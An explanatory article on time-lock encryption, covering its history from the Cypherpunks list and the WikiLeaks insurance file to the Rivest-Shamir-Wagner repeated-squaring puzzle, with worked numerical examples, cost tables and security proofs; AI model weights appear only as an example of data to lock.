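# Time-lock encryption: making data, including AI model weights, readable only after a set delay

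## What is time-lock encryption for?

Time-lock encryption encrypts data so that it becomes readable only after a set delay. The name comes from the time lock on a bank vault, which keeps the door shut until a certain hour, even to staff who know the combination. Anyone may hold a copy of a time-locked file, but the encryption is meant to stop everyone, ideally including the person who made it, from reading it until the delay is over.

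Ordinary encryption does not let the owner of a file set when it can be read. An encryption program uses a key, a short string of secret random bits, to turn data into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. Anyone who has the key can reverse the process at once, and no one else can, even after fifty years. The owner therefore decides who reads the file by deciding who gets the key. The online survey *Time-lock encryption* notes that it is easy to let one person, some people or everyone decrypt a file, but much harder to adjust when they can.

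Time-lock encryption is meant for cases where the owner of a key can't be relied on to keep it secret until a set date and then publish it. The owner might die, change their mind, give in to a threat or cheat, and these risks led people to study the problem. For some purposes, it is good enough for the owner to hold the key and publish it on the day.

### The problem and its first uses

In *Timed-Release Crypto*, Timothy May (1993) asked the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for programmers interested in using cryptography to protect privacy, how to send encrypted messages "into the future". He suggested that people who had arranged to have their bodies frozen might want to send money ahead to pay for their revival, safe from seizure and tax in the meantime. Others might have contracts that paid out decades later, or a message to deliver on their death unless they cancelled it. A software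 publisher might promise to release its source code in ten years.

May also required that both the ciphertext and the key be in circulation for the whole delay, say thirty years. If the sender keeps the key, the scheme is ordinary secrecy and needs no new cryptography. This requirement makes the problem hard, because something other than the sender's discretion has to prevent early decryption. May proposed a market of escrow agents, each holding a piece of the key without knowing what it opened. Any five of eight pieces, for example, would be enough to rebuild the key. Two years later, May (1995) described the proposal as more conceptual than practical.

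Three academic cryptographers took the problem up. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, defined the goal as encrypting a message so that nobody, "not even the sender", can decrypt it until a predetermined amount of time has passed. Their list of uses is more domestic than May's:

- A bidder in an auction seals a bid that nobody can open until bidding has closed.
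- A homeowner hands the lender a whole series of encrypted mortgage payments in digital cash, one of which becomes spendable at the start of each month.
- A diarist closes a diary for fifty years.
- A government gets the keys to encrypted messages, as under other key-escrow schemes, but only after a fixed period such as a year.

In each case, the lock takes away a choice that someone would otherwise have. The auctioneer cannot read the bids early, a bidder who has second thoughts cannot refuse to open one, and the homeowner cannot skip a monthly payment. The uses differ in how much timing error they can tolerate. A sealed bid is useless if it opens an hour before the auction closes, but a diary can probably open a few years late without harming anyone.

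Later writers added more uses. *Time-lock encryption* mentions document embargoes and files that people lock away from themselves. It also describes a use in malware, where a malicious program starts by solving a small puzzle and the antivirus scanner stops monitoring before the program finishes and unpacks its harmful part. Current research still cites the original uses, such as sealed-bid auctions and delayed access to confidential records in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026).

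### What can go wrong when people hold the key

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, tried something close to May's message-on-death in 2010. On 30 July it posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file called insurance.aes256 online, and it mailed copies to supporters on dozens of USB sticks. The letter with the sticks, quoted in Australian Book Review's *A bomb in every download* (2011), promised that "a second mechanism" would make the keys public if anything went wrong. WikiLeaks would not discuss the file, and its editor-in-chief, Julian Assange, only hinted at making sure that "important parts of history do not disappear", according to Associated Press' *WikiLeaks posts huge encrypted file to Web* (2010).

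Outsiders had to guess how the key would be released. Brunton, in *Keyspace*, presumes a dead man's switch, which would send out the key if the organisation went silent for some number of days. *Time-lock encryption* reports the general assumption that trusted supporters held copies of the key. Either way, the encryption itself did not enforce the plan. Any supporter with the key could fall out with WikiLeaks and publish it at any time. If only one supporter had the key, that person could lose it or decide not to release it, and the file would stay locked permanently.

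A different WikiLeaks file soon provided an example of the first kind. WikiLeaks had given the Guardian newspaper an encrypted archive of unredacted US diplomatic cables, along with the password. The archive later turned up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meanwhile, the Guardian journalist David Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks with the password printed in it, and a reader connected the two. The security expert Bruce Schneier pieced together this sequence in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* (2011). The Register (2011) reported the Guardian's defence that it had understood the password to be temporary and due to expire within hours. Leigh called what the book printed "obsolete and harmless", according to The Independent's *Uncensored WikiLeaks cables posted online*.

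A password of this kind cannot expire, whatever Assange had told Leigh. The server went offline, but the key to a given ciphertext still opens every copy of it. The insurance file had a different password, which nobody had revealed. McGinnes (2011) explained this in *Decrypting WikiLeaks insurance file* to people who had confused the two.

A time lock can fail in two ways. *Early opening* means that someone reads the data before the intended date. *Failed release* means that the data becomes readable much later than intended, or never. Protecting against one tends to increase the risk of the other. For example, giving the key to more people makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. Losing the encrypted data is also a failed release, even if the lock itself works perfectly. When May first described the scheme, a reader named Dave Deltorto asked about the failure rate of disk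 drives, and May (1993) quoted the question in a reply to the list.

A time lock would not have given WikiLeaks quite what it wanted, either. The insurance file was supposed to open if something happened to Assange, and mathematics alone cannot detect an event such as an arrest. *Time-lock encryption* suggests a partial substitute that works for digital money. The owner of some bitcoins gives a friend a time-locked copy of the keys that control them. While free, the owner can move the coins to a new address before the lock opens, which makes the friend's copy worthless. If the owner is dead or in prison, the friend eventually gets the coins. The method does not work for secrets, because the owner has no way to make the sealed copy worthless, so a time-locked archive of cables would open on schedule whether or not anything had happened to Assange.

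### Two ways to hold a key back

Stewart (1995) argued on the Cypherpunks list that time-lock encryption should be impossible because "algorithms aren't timebound". A decryption program has no built-in access to the date, and adding a clock check would not help, since the solver (the party trying to open the lock) could set the clock forward or delete the check. Stewart also argued that if someone can work out the key in the future from pieces that exist today, someone can work it out from those pieces today.

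There are two known ways to delay decryption. In the first, all the information needed to decrypt the data is available from the start, but working out the key is slow. The creator of the lock hides the key behind a *time-lock puzzle*, a computation that the solver must carry out step by step and that takes, say, a month. A solver who starts today will have the key in a month. In the second, one or more *trustees* promise to publish a secret on a given date, and the public lacks the information needed for decryption until they do.

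In 1996, Rivest and colleagues described both routes, trustees and puzzles, and the main defect of each. Trustees may prove untrustworthy, although splitting the secret among several of them helps. The time a puzzle takes depends on the solver's hardware. *Timelock Encryption* (Melissaris and Romailler, 2025) still sorts the field into puzzle-based and authority-based techniques. The authority may now be a network of computers run by separate organisations, such as drand, which publishes a fresh value at fixed times. *How to build time-lock encryption* (Liu, Jager and colleagues, 2015) proposed a third route, which would use the growth of the Bitcoin blockchain as a public clock. It would need neither a trustee nor a long computation by the reader, but it relies on a form of encryption that nobody can yet run efficiently.

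### Only the short key goes under the lock

With either route, the creator first encrypts the data in the ordinary way with a fresh random key, the *content key*, and publishes or stores the ciphertext. The creator then time-locks only the content key. This key is now commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the data is a diary entry or the 1.4-gigabyte insurance file.

Rivest and colleagues recommended that trustees hold shares of a key, so that they don't have to store the message and the ciphertext can sit somewhere public. With a puzzle, locking only the key makes the length of the delay independent of the size of the data. In both cases, the ciphertext must be secure on its own for the whole period. If the content key is short enough to guess, or the encryption method turns out to be weak, an attacker can ignore the time lock and attack the ciphertext directly.

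The same arrangement would apply to an AI model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights, the model's code and suitable hardware can run it. Stored as a file, 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, but the content key would still be 32 bytes. Like the cables, weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, so a developer who wanted to set a release date for them would face the problem May described.

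### Work that does not divide

Most people's first idea for a puzzle is to encrypt the data with a deliberately short key and let the solver try every possibility. Suppose one computer can test a million keys a second and the creator wants a delay of about a month. A 42-bit key has about 4.4 trillion values, and the computer will on average find the right one after testing half of them, which takes around 25 days.

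Rivest and colleagues discussed this scheme in order to reject it. The solver might find the key by luck on the first afternoon. Worse, the search can be run in parallel. A thousand computers, each trying a thousandth of the keys, will finish in about 37 minutes, so the delay depends on the solver's budget.

A time-lock puzzle needs *sequential* work, in which each step requires the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't speed it up. Rivest and colleagues compared it to pregnancy, where two women cannot produce a baby in four and a half months. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* gives the modern version of the requirement, in which opening the puzzle must take a chosen number *T* of sequential steps even for a solver with many processors, while the work of making it may grow only with the logarithm of *T*. The creator can therefore double the delay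 with almost no extra work.

The best-known puzzle requires the solver to square a number repeatedly *modulo n*, which means dividing each result by *n* and keeping only the remainder. For example, take *n* = 3233 and start from 100. The square of 100 is 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 301 when divided by 3233. Squaring 301 and taking the remainder gives 77, and doing the same with 77 gives 2696. Each step needs the result of the one before, and there is no known general way to reach the millionth number much faster than by calculating all the earlier ones, unless the solver knows the prime factors of *n*.

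That fact is how *n* splits into primes. Here 3233 is 53 times 61, which a person can work out by hand. Multiplying two primes is easy at any size, but recovering them from the product, called *factoring*, becomes very hard as they grow. No published method can factor the product of two well-chosen primes of more than three hundred digits each in a practical time on existing computers. The puzzle's creator picks the primes and so knows a shortcut through the chain of squarings, while the solver has only *n* and has to do the squarings.

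### Work done and dates on a calendar

Even a flawless puzzle of this kind opens only after someone has computed a set number of steps, not on a set date. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, so if nobody starts until year five, the answer arrives around year fifteen, or perhaps a little sooner if computers have improved. If nobody ever runs the computation, the puzzle stays unsolved. A faster computer solves it sooner. The creator chooses the number of steps but can only estimate how long each one will take on hardware that may not exist yet.

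Assange had met the same difficulty years before the insurance file. In a 2002 message to the Cypherpunks list, which Brunton quotes, he considered using a problem too hard to solve with current technology and relying on progress in computing to make it solvable. He concluded that "the future isn't predictable enough to do this over the longer term."

A trustee, by contrast, can publish the key at a set time. Everyone who holds the ciphertext can then open it at the same moment, whether on a laptop or in a data centre. With a puzzle, whoever started earliest on the fastest machine can read the data first and need not tell anyone else. Rivest and colleagues therefore recommended trustees where the timing had to be precise, and thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month or so.

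## How does the Rivest, Shamir and Wagner puzzle work?

The short-key lock that Rivest and colleagues rejected can be set to any average delay. To lock a message for an average of *T* seconds against a computer that tests *S* keys a second, the creator encrypts it with a key of about log₂(2*ST*) bits and then discards the key. The factor of 2 is needed because the computer finds the key, on average, after testing half the possible keys.

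Rivest, Shamir and Wagner credited this kind of puzzle to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who wanted it for a different purpose. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model*, describe Merkle's scheme as a way for two people to agree on a secret key by solving one puzzle, while an eavesdropper has to solve many. If the two people need about *N* steps, the eavesdropper needs about *N*². Merkle's scheme only needs the eavesdropper's total work to be large. Guessing is poorly suited to a time lock, which has to control when the work finishes.

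### Why a short key makes a poor lock

One defect of relying on a key search for the delay is that many computers can share the work. The volunteer project distributed.net pooled spare computer time to search for a 64-bit key to RC5, the cipher that Rivest and colleagues used with a much longer key in their 1996 design. The search took 331,252 people 1,757 days, according to *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002). The project's peak speed, according to the announcement, equaled that of 45,998 desktop computers of the day. One such computer working alone would have needed about 85,000 years to test the same number of keys.

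The other defect is that the finishing time is random. The RC5 search ended after trying about 85% of the possible keys. An earlier distributed.net search, for a key to the DES cipher, tried almost 90%. McNett (1998), in *The secret message is*, contrasted this with two previous contests in which searchers were lucky and found the key much sooner. The key is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the search can take anywhere from zero to 2*T. One lock in twenty will therefore open within the first tenth of its intended delay, even if the creator has estimated the solver's speed perfectly.

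Using many short keys makes the total search time more predictable. *Time-lock encryption* suggests requiring, say, 100 of them, so that lucky and unlucky searches average out. If each search takes a hundredth of the intended delay on average, the total will typically land within about 6% of the target. But a solver with a large enough budget can still open the lock early by dividing each search among many machines.

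### Building the puzzle

Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation with a fixed number of steps that the solver has to do in order but the creator can skip. They adapted a random number generator by Blum, Blum and Shub, which produces its output by repeatedly squaring a number modulo *n*. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *n* can compute any term in the generator's sequence without computing the earlier ones.

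The creator makes the puzzle as follows:

1. Choose two large random primes, *p* and *q*, and multiply them to get the modulus, n = pq. Also calculate φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), which will be needed for the shortcut.
2. Choose the delay, *T* seconds, and estimate *S*, the number of squarings modulo *n* that the solver can do each second. The number of squarings in the puzzle is t = T × S.
3. Choose a random content key, *K*, and encrypt the data with it. The 1996 paper suggested at least 160 bits, to put guessing out of reach for the lifetime of the puzzle.
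4. Choose a random number *a* between 1 and *n*, and calculate b = a^(2^t) mod n using the shortcut.
5. Publish *n*, *a*, *t*, the encrypted data and the locked key, which is K + b mod n.
6. Erase everything else, including *p*, *q*, *b* and *K*.

The expression a^(2^t) is *a* squared *t* times. Each squaring doubles the exponent, giving *a*², *a*⁴, *a*⁸ and so on. The solver does the *t* squarings to get *b*, then subtracts *b* from the locked key to get *K*.

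Until then, *b* masks K, because someone who sees only the sum K + b mod n cannot separate the two without finding one of them. Other operations can replace addition. In *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, Rivest (2019) combines the message with *b* by exclusive-or, an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated with the same *b*.

Every solver without the factors has to do the same *t* squarings, whichever key the creator chose, whereas the work needed to find a short key by searching depends partly on luck.

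### A worked example

Take *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, which are far too small for real use. Then *n* = 253 and φ(*n*) = 10 × 22 = 220. Let *a* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 253:

| Squaring | Result before division | Remainder | Power of 2 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2^2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 2^4 |
| 3 | 256 | 3 | 2^8 |
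| 4 | 9 | 9 | 2^16 |
| 5 | 81 | 81 | 2^32 |
| 6 | 6,561 | 236 | 2^64 |
| 7 | 55,696 | 36 | 2^128 |
| 8 | 1,296 | 31 | 2^256 |
| 9 | 961 | 202 | 2^512 |
| 10 | 40,804 | 71 | 2^1024 |

So *b* = 71. If the content key is 100, the creator publishes 100 + 71 = 171. The solver gets 71 from the table and recovers 171 − 71 = 100.

The creator's shortcut uses a theorem of Euler's, which *Time-lock puzzles* (2023) sets out for this puzzle. If *a* shares no factor with *n*, then *a* raised to the power φ(*n*) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Here that means 2^220 leaves 1. The exponent the creator needs is 2^10 = 1024, which is four lots of 220 with 144 left over. Each lot of 220 only multiplies the answer by 1, so 2^1024 and 2^144 leave the same remainder. In general, the creator replaces the enormous exponent 2^t with

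e = 2^t mod φ(n)

and calculates a^e mod n. In the example *e* = 144, which is 128 + 16. The table gives 36 for 2^128 and 9 for 2^16, and 36 × 9 = 324, which leaves 71. The creator has used seven squarings and one multiplication to reach the answer that cost the solver ten squarings.

The saving is small because *t* is small. Suppose *t* is a million instead. The solver's method now needs a million squarings, but the creator finds that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220. Since 56 = 32 + 16 + 8, the answer is 81 × 9 × 3 = 2,187, which leaves 163. Finding the 56 takes about twenty more squarings, modulo 220, because the creator can build up the exponent 1,000,000 by repeated doubling in the same way.

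Cryptographers call secret information of this kind a *trapdoor*. Here the trapdoor is the pair of primes, but φ(*n*) works just as well because anyone who knows it can find the primes. Since φ(*n*) = *n* − (*p* + *q*) + 1, someone who learns that φ(*n*) is 220 can work out that *p* and *q* add up to 34. The only two numbers that add up to 34 and multiply to 253 are 11 and 23. Calculating φ(*n*) from *n* is therefore provably as hard as factoring *n*, as Rivest and colleagues said.

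The creator has to erase the primes, because anyone who keeps them, or finds them on an old backup, can open the lock in a fraction of a second. Once every copy is erased, the creator has to do the squarings like everyone else, which meets the goal of locking out even the sender. Outsiders have to trust that the creator erased the primes, because the published numbers don't prove it.

The small example has another weakness, which a real puzzle has to avoid. The twenty-first squaring gives 4, the same as the first, so the chain repeats every twenty numbers. A solver facing the million-step version could notice the repetition after 21 squarings and read off the answer, because the millionth number is the same as the twentieth, 163.

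In a footnote, Rivest and colleagues explain that the creator can choose *p*, *q* and *a* to guarantee that any loop is very long. They didn't expect this precaution to be necessary, because large random choices should avoid short loops with overwhelming probability. They thought that even always using *a* = 2 should be safe. They considered perfection in the number theory "probably overkill", since an attacker could in principle guess *K*.

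### What each side pays

With a modulus of realistic size, the difference between the two sides becomes enormous. Cap's *RSW time-lock puzzles*, the documentation for a tool that keeps bots off websites, gives measured speeds for a 2048-bit modulus, a number of about 617 digits. An Apple M3 laptop running the puzzle in a web browser took 2.39 microseconds per squaring, or roughly 420,000 squarings a second. At that speed, the costs are:

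| Delay on this laptop | Solver's squarings (*t*) | Creator's squarings to find *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 420 thousand | about 19 |
| 1 day | 36 billion | about 35 |
| 30 days | 1.1 trillion | about 40 |
| 10 years | 130 trillion | about 47 |
| 100 years | 1.3 quadrillion | about 50 |

The creator also has to calculate a^e mod n. This takes about 3,000 multiplications however long the delay is, because *e* is smaller than *n* and so has at most 2,048 bits. The same laptop can do this in about seven milliseconds. Generating the primes takes longer, between half a second and three seconds on Cap's server.

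Going from 30 days to 100 years multiplies the solver's work by about 1,200 and adds ten squarings to the creator's. Each extra squaring in the right-hand column roughly doubles the delay, so the solver's work grows exponentially with the part of the creator's work that depends on the delay. The shortcut is only worth using instead of doing all *t* squarings when *t* is well above 3,000.

In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) point out that several known problems seem to need step-by-step work, but it is much harder to find one that also lets someone quickly generate an instance along with its solution. When they wrote, the 1996 puzzle and its variants were the only candidates that met the standard definition, in which the time to make a puzzle is essentially independent of the time to solve it.

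A hash function scrambles its input into a short, random-looking output. Feeding each output back in makes a chain, and nobody knows how to skip steps in it. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest mentioned this as another way to build a slow computation, but said that algebra brings "other useful properties". The creator of a hash chain has no trapdoor, so they have to compute the whole chain too.

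*Time-lock encryption* describes a partial remedy. A creator with 30 processors can run 30 separate chains at the same time for a day, then use the end of each chain to encrypt the start of the next. The solver has to go through them one at a time, which takes 30 days. The creator finishes sooner but still does as much computing in total as the solver.

Mahmoody and colleagues proved that an idealised hash function cannot give anything like the 1996 puzzle's gap between the work of making a puzzle and the time needed to solve it. If a creator makes a puzzle using a thousand calls to the function, a solver with enough processors can open it in about a thousand rounds of parallel calls, however long the creator meant it to take.

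Some newer designs avoid repeated squaring but require more work from the creator. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* lists one based on lattice problems, which come from a different area of mathematics. The creator's work in that design grows with the square root of *t*. Ignoring factors that depend on the security level, the 30-day lock in the table would take the creator about a million steps, compared with 40 squarings to find *e* and 3,000 multiplications to use it in the 1996 method.

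### A short delay in practice

Cap uses the puzzle for delays of under a second. A visitor's browser has to solve one before it can access the website, which delays a single visitor only briefly but slows down anyone running thousands of bots. Cap offers this as an experimental option because graphics processors can speed up its usual puzzle, which is a search.

A busy server has to make puzzles with very little computation, so Cap goes further than the 1996 shortcut. The server picks a number *g* and calculates h = g^(2^t) mod n only once, at setup. For each visitor, it then picks a random 256-bit number *r* and calculates x = g^r and y = h^r, both modulo *n*. The visitor's browser receives *x* and has to square it *t* times. The result is *y*, because raising to the power *r* and then squaring *t* times gives the same answer as squaring first.

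In the worked example, if *g* = 2, then *h* is 71. Choosing *r* = 3 makes *x* equal to 2³, or 8, and *y* equal to 71³ modulo 253, or 169. Squaring 8 ten times modulo 253 also gives 169. According to Cap, making a puzzle this way takes about 2 milliseconds, while solving one takes 300 to 800 milliseconds on most hardware.

The server keeps *p* and *q* secret but doesn't need to erase them, because the delay is meant only for other people. It can also reuse the modulus if it picks a new starting number each time. The value of *b* depends only on *n*, *a* and *t*, so a solver who knew all three in advance could finish the squarings before the locked key arrived. For the same reason, a creator who always uses *a* = 2 needs a new modulus for every lock.

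### The limits its designers stated

Rivest and colleagues acknowledged that the puzzle controls time only approximately, because *S* is an estimate and computers differ in speed. They gave the example of gallium arsenide circuits, which switch faster than silicon ones. They thought the problem manageable because the solving time depended on the speed of a solver's fastest single machine, not on their total budget. In 1996 they judged that ordinary consumers could buy hardware within a small constant factor of the speed available to large intelligence organisations.

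Even a small difference in speed can change the opening date a lot. In Cap's measurements, an iPhone 12 took 8.57 microseconds per squaring, so a lock that opens after 30 days on the M3 laptop would take that phone about 108 days. Rivest and colleagues defined *S* as the speed of "the solver", but a published puzzle may have many solvers. Abadi, Grigor and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles*, point out that the creator has to set *S* for the most powerful solver in the world, or that solver will open the lock early. With *S* set that way, everyone with a slower machine gets the data late.

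Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* that "step-lock" would be a more accurate name, since the puzzle fixes the number of steps and not the time. Rivest later designed a puzzle to last 35 years, but he misjudged the speed of future hardware by a wide margin. One programmer, and then a separate team, solved it after 20 years.

The designers' other main caveat was that a computer has to work on the puzzle for the whole delay. But a solver can save the latest number in the chain and continue later or on a faster machine.

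The computation required grows quickly with the number of puzzles. Rivest and colleagues had in mind a homeowner making monthly mortgage payments. If the homeowner makes twelve separate puzzles, which take from one to twelve months to solve, the lender has to start them all at once and use 78 months of processor time to get a year's payments on schedule.

Abadi and colleagues describe a later design by Abadi and Kiayias that avoids this by putting the information needed for each puzzle inside the solution to the previous one. The lender then solves twelve one-month puzzles in a row, which takes 12 months of processor time. This design only works if the intervals are equal and all the puzzles have the same creator. With ordinary puzzles from two unrelated senders, one lasting 24 hours and the other 40, a solver who wants both messages on time has to run both computations, which takes 64 hours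 of processor time.

Rivest and colleagues suggested delays of under a month or so because of this cost. They were not claiming that the mathematics weakens after that, or that hardware speeds can't be predicted further ahead.

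## Why should more computers not open the lock sooner?

A time-lock puzzle is only useful if a company with a million processors has to wait roughly as long as a hobbyist with one. For the 1996 puzzle, this depends on the *sequentiality assumption* that, without the trapdoor, no amount of parallel hardware makes *t* squarings modulo *n* much faster than doing them one by one. The assumption is unproved, but theorems about restricted kinds of solver give some evidence for it, and no much faster parallel method is known.

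### Sharing the work of one squaring

*Time-lock encryption* quotes Rivest and colleagues, who thought parallel work might speed up each squaring slightly but knew of no obvious way to divide the puzzle among many computers.

A 64-bit processor stores a 2048-bit number as 32 words of 64 bits each. Squaring the number by long multiplication means multiplying each word by itself and each pair of different words together, which takes 528 multiplications. None of these depends on any other, so a chip with 528 multipliers can do them all at once. The chip then has to add up the results and find the remainder modulo *n*, much of which it can also do in parallel.

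Adding multipliers stops helping once all 528 multiplications are running at the same time. The additions still take several rounds, because a simple logic gate combines only two bits at a time. Parts of the answer depend on all 2,048 bits of the starting number, so at least 11 layers of gates have to work in turn (2^11 = 2,048). This limit depends on the size of *n*, not on *t*. A well-designed chip may do every squaring faster than a laptop and so open the lock sooner, but adding a second chip of the same kind doesn't open it any sooner.

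Dividing the chain between machines is much harder, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sequentiality assumption is that no cleverer way of dividing the work avoids this dependence.

### The formal definition

Bitansky and colleagues model the solver as a *circuit*, a network of logic gates. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates and represents the total computing resources. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output and represents the time needed when as much as possible runs in parallel.

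A time-lock puzzle then has to meet three conditions. They involve a security parameter, λ, which sets the length of the keys and other numbers:

- The creator can make the puzzle in time polynomial in λ and in the logarithm of *t*.
- An honest solver can open it in *t* steps, multiplied by some polynomial in λ.
- A circuit of polynomial size, with depth well below *t*, learns nothing about the key.

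The last condition takes the form of a guessing game. Pick any two possible keys, and let the solver know both. Flip a coin to choose one of them, lock it in a puzzle *Z* and hand over *Z*. The solver, a circuit *A* of polynomial size and depth at most t^ε, then guesses the result of the coin flip, *c*. The puzzle is secure if

Pr[A(Z) = c] ≤ 1/2 + μ(λ)

where μ is *negligible*, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. If the solver can do no better than guess when only two keys are possible, the puzzle has leaked nothing useful about which key it contains.

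The limit on size is necessary because a large enough circuit could test every possible factor of *n* at the same time and finish quickly. The limit on depth is looser than it looks because it depends on ε, a constant below 1 that Bitansky and colleagues call the gap. If ε is 0.9 and the puzzle takes a trillion steps, the definition rules out solvers that need up to about 63 billion steps but allows one that needs slightly more. A lock meant to last 30 days could therefore satisfy the definition and open after about two days.

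For squaring itself, cryptographers usually make the stricter assumption that a solver needs very nearly *t* steps. Katz, Loss and Xu, in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, also let the solver study the modulus for a long time before seeing the starting number. A lock that reuses a modulus has to withstand this preparation.

Proving that any puzzle meets the definition would settle some major open questions. Bitansky and colleagues point out that the existence of time-lock puzzles implies that P is not contained in NC. P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC is the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve much faster, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. If every problem in P were also in NC, no time-lock puzzle would be possible, because enough processors could always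 cut the delay short, though most other cryptography could remain secure.

### Why a faster route would expose the factors

Anyone who can factor *n* has the creator's shortcut, so opening the lock early can't be harder than factoring. It might be easier if there were a shortcut that didn't require the factors. Katz and colleagues prove that if factoring is hard, no such shortcut exists for a large class of solvers.

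However many processors a solver has, the largest power of the starting number, *a*, that it can reach at most doubles in exponent at each step, because multiplying two powers of *a* adds their exponents. In ten steps, a solver with 512 processors can calculate every power from *a*² to *a*^1024. A solver with one processor can calculate only ten of these powers in the same time, but it also reaches *a*^1024. After *t* − 1 steps, the largest exponent is at most 2^(*t*−1), which is half of what the puzzle requires.

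So a solver who gets the right answer in fewer than *t* steps must have used a different exponent that leaves the same remainder. The solver can then use the difference between the two exponents to factor the modulus.

The small puzzle from the previous section shows how. It had *n* = 253, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, and the answer was 71. Suppose someone reaches 71 in eight steps by calculating 2^144, with seven squarings to get to 2^128 and one multiplication by 2^16. The puzzle asked for 2^1024. The difference between the exponents is 1024 − 144 = 880, which is four times φ(*n*), or 220. Any multiple of φ(*n*) is enough to factor *n*:

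1. Halve 880 until the result is odd, which gives 55.
2. Calculate 2^55 modulo 253, which is 208.
3. Square 208 modulo 253, which gives 1. This means that 253 divides 208² − 1, which equals 207 × 209.
4. Since 253 divides neither 207 nor 209, each of them must contain one of its primes. The largest number that divides both 207 and 253 is 23, and the largest that divides both 209 and 253 is 11.

Some bases in step 2 reveal nothing, but a random one works at least half the time, which is why the theorem of Katz and colleagues has a factor of two in its bound. If nobody has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of factoring *n* in the time available, no solver of the kind they consider has more than a two-in-a-billion chance of opening the puzzle in fewer than *t* steps. The theorem applies when *a* is a square modulo *n* and both (*p* − 1)/2 and (*q* − 1)/2 are prime, as they are for 11 and 23.

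Katz and colleagues call the restriction on the solver the *strong algebraic group model*. The solver may do any ordinary computation and examine the digits of every number. But it must produce each new number modulo *n* by multiplying two earlier ones or inverting one, and disclose every such step. The proof uses this record to work out which exponent the solver used.

The argument fails without the record. In the older algebraic group model, a solver only has to give the exponent of its final answer. A fast solver could give 2^t, which is correct but reveals nothing about the factors. Katz and colleagues show that no proof in the older model can turn every such solver into a factoring method, unless factoring is easy anyway. This is because anyone could calculate the same answers slowly and use them in the method instead of the fast solver's.

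Rotem and Segev independently reached a similar conclusion in 2020 for a different class of solvers, which can add and multiply numbers modulo *n* but can't see their digits. Neither theorem includes the other, because the solvers in the other theorem can see the digits but can't add. Freitag and Komargodski, in *The Cost of Statistical Security in Interactive Proofs for Repeated Squaring*, call the two results "a compelling explanation" for the lack of progress against the assumption in the previous three decades. Anyone who sped up the chain by rearranging the arithmetic would also have found a new way to factor, which mathematicians had been seeking for much longer.

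### A problem that is hard in theory and easy in practice

A creator should be cautious about relying on a theorem about solvers that never see digits. *On the Analysis of Cryptographic Assumptions in the Generic Ring Model* (Jager and Schwenk, 2012) shows that a familiar problem is as hard as factoring for such solvers, although an ordinary computer can solve it almost instantly.

The problem is to calculate the *Jacobi symbol* of a number *x* modulo *n*. When *n* is the product of two primes and *x* shares no factor with it, the symbol is +1 if *x* is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo only one. For example, suppose *x* = 5 and *n* = 253, which is 11 × 23. Modulo 11, 5 is a square, because 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. It is not a square modulo 23, so the symbol is −1.

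That calculation used the factors, but a computer can also find the symbol without them. A classical theorem called quadratic reciprocity lets it swap the 5 and the 253, in this case without changing the sign. Dividing 253 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. The only squares modulo 5, apart from 0, are 1 and 4, so 3 isn't a square and the symbol is −1. With large numbers, the computer repeats the swap and the division until the numbers are small, much as in the ancient method for finding a greatest common divisor.

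A solver in the *generic ring model* can't do this. The numbers are held in a black box, and the solver can only use the box to add, subtract, multiply or divide two of them modulo *n*, or to check whether two are equal. Inside the box, 253 is the same as 0, so the remainder when 253 is divided by 5 is undefined.

Jager and Schwenk's proof uses the fact that arithmetic modulo *n* amounts to separate arithmetic modulo *p* and modulo *q*. Suppose a sequence of operations turns one input into 0 and another into 1. Some third number matches the first input modulo *q* and the second modulo *p*. The same operations turn it into a number that is 0 modulo *q* and 1 modulo *p*, and the greatest common divisor of that number and *n* is *q*. So if a solver's calculations often give zero for some inputs and not for others, as they must for the solver to get any information from them, someone can use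 those calculations to factor *n*.

Earlier examples of problems that were hard in an idealised model but easy in reality had been artificial, but the Jacobi symbol is a standard tool, closely related to a problem that many encryption schemes rely on. Jager and Schwenk conclude that a proof in the generic ring model is weak evidence that a problem is hard on a real computer. They still see value in such proofs, which rule out every method that works regardless of how the numbers are written down.

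This weakens Rotem and Segev's theorem more than that of Katz and colleagues, whose solvers can see digits and so can calculate Jacobi symbols. But the model used by Katz and colleagues would not cover a method that assembled the answer directly from digits, without multiplying earlier numbers together.

The Jacobi symbol also causes a small leak in the 1996 puzzle. The mask *b* is the result of a squaring, so its symbol is always +1. A solver who knows that the content key is one of two values can subtract each from the locked key and calculate the symbol of the result. The right value always gives +1. The wrong one gives −1 about half the time, and the solver can then rule it out. The solver can therefore guess correctly about three times in four without doing any of the long chain, so the puzzle, taken literally, fails the formal definition. For a random 160-bit key, the leak only halves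 the number of candidates, from 2^160 to 2^159, which makes no practical difference.

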